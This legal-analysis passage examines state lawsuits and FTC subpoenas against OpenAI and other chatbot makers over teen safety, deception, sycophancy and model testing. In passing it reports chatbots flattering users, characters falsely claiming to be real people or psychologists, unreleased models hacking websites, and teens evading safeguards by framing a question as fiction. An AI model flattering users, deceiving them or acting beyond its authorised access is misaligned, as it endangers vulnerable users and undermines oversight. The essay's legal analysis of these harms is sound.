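The First Amendment prevents states from punishing protected speech through new laws or lawsuits under existing ones. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, even when the speech had allegedly led to a minor's suicide. The company also relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

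Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, according to National Law Review. The parties settled before an appeals court could review her decision, and other judges do not have to follow it.

Critics attacked the ruling at once. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question for the judge was who the speaker was. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also concludes that she was wrong. Goldman's objection is persuasive, and a state whose case depends on ChatGPT's sentences not being speech could lose on appeal.

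The states don't need to go that far, because the Constitution does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. In the TikTok case, the Scott Circuit Court relied on this rule and found that Kentucky was challenging how TikTok designed and marketed its product, not what users posted. The judge left open whether later evidence might show that the claims intruded on TikTok's editorial choices. But Goldman cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a judge rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because speech doesn't lose protection by being engaging.

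The strength of the free-speech defence is therefore likely to depend on what a state demands. A court can easily order OpenAI to stop making a false claim about parental alerts. Florida's request that ChatGPT stop using first-person language is much more vulnerable to the defence, because it would dictate the chatbot's words. Demands about sycophancy fall somewhere in between. A state would call sycophancy a design choice that OpenAI makes in training, while OpenAI could compare deciding how agreeable its chatbot should be to an editor deciding on a magazine's tone.

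The coverage mentions no ruling yet on OpenAI's free-speech defence in the federal suit over the Florida State University shooting. California courts still have to address both the free-speech and Section 230 questions in the families' cases they have grouped together.

### Specific promises and vague ones

The puffery defence is weaker the more a statement tells parents about what a product does. In the TikTok case, Kentucky identified specific statements by executives about screen-time tools and content moderation and explained why it thought they were misleading. The judge found this sufficient and declined to apply the stricter pleading rule for fraud.

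OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is closer to those statements than to a slogan, because investigators can test what ChatGPT does by default. The company's non-profit mission and general promises to develop AI responsibly are much vaguer. The Massachusetts ruling is of limited help here because the high court considered only Section 230. It did not decide whether the statements the state had quoted from Meta's chief executive and head of safety were specific enough to deceive anyone.

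The judge in *Garcia* went further in one respect, allowing a claim under Florida's consumer-protection statute based partly on characters that insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Psychologist". Goldman objects that these statements and labels were part of the fiction, not marketing. If other judges disagree with him, a state could use a chatbot's replies as evidence of deception, which would help Florida's argument about ChatGPT imitating a person.

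OpenAI will probably cite *Walters*, a defamation case. The law firm Quinn Emanuel summarises the ruling as holding that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. But consumer protection law has different requirements from defamation law, and a disclaimer inside the app doesn't necessarily correct an advertisement outside it. The argument that reasonable people don't take ChatGPT's answers as fact is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promotion of its model as a team of experts.

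### When a user acts on a reply

To win on negligence or a defective product, a state must prove that ChatGPT caused an injury, and OpenAI can argue that a user's own decision or condition was the real cause. In its answer to the Raine family, OpenAI wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, and that a full reading of his chats shows the chatbot did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). In the Florida State University case, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

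OpenAI's defences in the two cases differ. In the Raine case, OpenAI had the warning signs in its own logs, so the dispute is about whether a better response would have saved Adam Raine. His history of suicidal thoughts doesn't settle that, because a vulnerable user may be the person a safeguard is meant to help. In the shooting case, OpenAI also disputes that the signs were clear enough to act on. A question about ammunition can come from a hunter, and a system that reported every such question to the police would mostly report innocent people.

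Jess Miers, an internet-law scholar, told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. Her argument seems fair for an adult who spends an hour tricking a model, but it is less convincing for a teenager who gets past a safeguard by saying that a question is for a story, since a company can expect teenagers to try that.

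Courts have decided little about causation so far. The *Garcia* judge accepted that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk, but relied only on the mother's allegations and heard no evidence. The causation defence also matters less to the core of the state cases, because a deception claim generally doesn't require an injury. An unfairness claim requires an actual or likely injury, but a pattern across many conversations can show that better than one disputed death.

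### Products and services

Strict product liability makes a seller responsible for a dangerous defect even if the seller took reasonable care. It generally doesn't apply to services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings in the California cases, according to National Law Review. If a court agreed, OpenAI would defeat the defective-design claims.

Courts are split on whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia*, the judge treated Character.AI as a product for defects in the app's design but not for its ideas. The judge also let the family pursue Google as the maker of a component. If other courts agreed, a developer could be liable when its model runs inside another company's chatbot.

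Goldman argues that an app's defects can't be separated from its ideas, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app says. This objection is strong against claims about sycophancy, which exists only in the replies, and weaker against claims about age checks or a broken alert. Goldman also argued that a missing age check could not be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one. That argument weakened in June 2025, a month after the *Garcia* ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, although the decision doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots.

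Florida and Arkansas have the most to lose on this point because both allege defective design. The other October suits would mostly survive, because consumer-protection laws cover services as well as goods.

### Preemption

Federal law can displace state law when Congress says so expressly, when Congress regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, or when a state rule conflicts with a federal one. Section 230 displaces some state law expressly, as does a clause in COPPA, the children's privacy law, which bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it. In *Jones v. Google*, however, the federal appeals court for the western states held that this clause does not block state claims that follow the same rules as COPPA. That would help Florida, which uses COPPA as its standard of fairness.

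President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to act against state AI laws, which a president cannot repeal by order. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful output. It also called for a bill that would create a national standard but leave lawful state protections for children in place.

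The order targets state laws written for AI, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which it criticises by name. A state suing OpenAI under a general ban on deception is enforcing a law that also covers other businesses, such as car dealers and gyms.

| Federal measure | State laws written for AI | General consumer-protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Directs agencies to oppose burdensome ones | Not a stated target |
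| Justice Department task force | Can ask courts to strike them down | Outside its stated task |
| 2025 moratorium proposals in Congress | Would have suspended many of them for years | Largely exempt |
| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress to override burdensome ones | Would survive, but states could not regulate AI development |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. A late version had exempted laws on unfair or deceptive practices and on children's online safety if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. OpenAI could have used that condition to argue against a sweeping injunction. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed that December.

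The 2026 framework recommends that states remain free to use general law to protect children and consumers from AI companies, but not to regulate how companies develop models or penalise a developer for somebody else's unlawful use of one. Most of the October claims about safety advertising would survive under a statute that followed these recommendations. Florida's and Arkansas's requests to restrict new models probably would not, and the claims about shootings would be in doubt. The reporting on the October suits mentions no enacted federal law that would block them.

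State AI laws also remain in force unless a court or Congress stops them. xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "undress" people in photographs. On 4 September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continues, finding that the public interest strongly favoured the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). Gizmodo notes that the judge has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

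### The FTC's demands

On 14 October 2026, the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic its demands for marketing and safety documents. The agency also wants documents on privacy policies, and plans to make top executives testify about their products and to send further demands to outside AI organisations. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) attributes most of the details to a person familiar with the inquiry.

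An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had disclosed its investigation about two weeks earlier and said it began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the investigation also covers other companies. The FTC has not accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

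Curi describes the demands as one of several steps the Trump administration has taken to look tough on AI companies after their unreleased models hacked websites. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which had announced the previous week that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately. The administration is thus trying to limit state AI laws while itself applying general consumer law to AI developers.

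Federal and state inquiries can run at the same time. The FTC can share its files with state officials who promise to keep them confidential and use them for law enforcement, so a document that OpenAI gave to the FTC may be used in a state's case. OpenAI also has to keep its answers consistent, since both investigators could use conflicting sworn accounts of the same incident against it.

States have some stronger remedies than the FTC. They can seek civil penalties for a company's first unfair or deceptive practice, which the FTC generally can't, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers. The FTC has priority under COPPA, the children's privacy law. Once it sues a company for breaking the COPPA rules, a state can't start its own COPPA suit against that company over the same rules until the federal case ends, though the state could still sue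 under its own consumer law.

The FTC could also weaken the state cases without preempting them. Arizona's statute, like Massachusetts's, lets courts use the FTC's interpretations as guidance. If the agency adopts its July proposal that hallucinations don't in themselves raise a consumer-protection issue, OpenAI could cite that position against Arizona's claim about inaccurate medical and legal advice. An Arizona judge could disagree with the FTC, but would probably want a good reason.

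### General law as AI oversight

Supporters of using existing law point out that it is available now, whereas Congress has argued over a national AI law for years. The Lawfare essay makes this case on behalf of chatbot users. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that courts should hold the companies accountable for real-world harms, and EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026) welcomed the Massachusetts decision as a step towards that. General law also applies to what a company did, so a ban on misleading parents covers any model, whereas a statute listing approved safeguards could be out of date by the time it took effect.

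Goldman, the most forceful critic, called *Garcia* extremely dangerous for the whole AI industry and warned that plaintiffs' lawyers might destroy it. Nineteen months later that looks exaggerated, although Character Technologies did cite possible liability from lawsuits when it filed for bankruptcy. His narrower complaint, that judges are improvising rules for a technology they find confusing, has held up better. Silverman and Wilson's concern about open-ended terms such as "unfair" is similar. A developer can't learn from any of these statutes how many missed suicide warnings a court will tolerate, and may not find out until a jury decides that its own rate was too high.

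A settlement or a few consistent rulings could supply some of the missing detail, but courts could also issue conflicting rulings. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts that will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel. In *Meta's Bay State Blues*, the law firm Ifrah Law expects that if states win public nuisance cases, the resulting patchwork of requirements may increase interest in federal rules. OpenAI already prefers national rules and has objected that a case against one company leaves its competitors alone.

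Another weakness, which the attorneys general have in effect conceded, is that states usually enforce consumer law after the harm has occurred. In December 2025 they asked companies for audits and tests before release because no ordinary UDAP statute requires them. Ferguson agrees, according to Curi, that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, but the FTC has no general power to approve a model before its launch either. A state can seek an injunction to prevent a likely injury, but it has to know about the danger, and the company usually finds out first.

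Delayed enforcement is a bigger problem with a frontier developer than with a companion app. A state can investigate a chatbot that flatters its users, negotiate with the company and get the product changed while most users remain unharmed. But if an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, a penalty three years later would be almost useless.

### Halting model development from a state court

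Critics of state action worry most about a single judge setting national policy, and granting the requests by Florida and Arkansas to restrict new models would come close to that. A court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to act outside the state. A developer can't train a separate model for each state, so a county judge's order to stop OpenAI's training would affect users in all 50 states and abroad.

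The Supreme Court has limited states' power to regulate conduct outside their borders, though it has not applied those limits to AI. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it held that Alabama could not punish the carmaker in order to change conduct that was lawful in other states. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. Together, the decisions suggest that a state has more freedom to control what a company sells to its residents than what the company does in laboratories elsewhere.

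An order barring OpenAI from offering a new model in Florida until the model had passed certain tests would therefore be easier to defend than an order not to train one. Such orders might have much the same effect as a training ban if enough large states imposed them, but OpenAI could choose to give up the Florida market rather than comply. Florida would still have to show that its consumer statute authorises the order and that the tests address a violation it has proved.

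California is in a better position. OpenAI has its headquarters there, so a San Francisco court has broad power over the company and would not be regulating research in another state. California's November suit also seeks changes to the testing practices behind the Hugging Face breach. A judge who found those practices dangerous could properly order OpenAI to isolate its test machines and monitor every run, even though any delay would affect customers everywhere. A general ban on developing more capable models would be hard to justify even in California, because most of that work has not injured anyone and the judge would have no legal standard for deciding when the work could resume.
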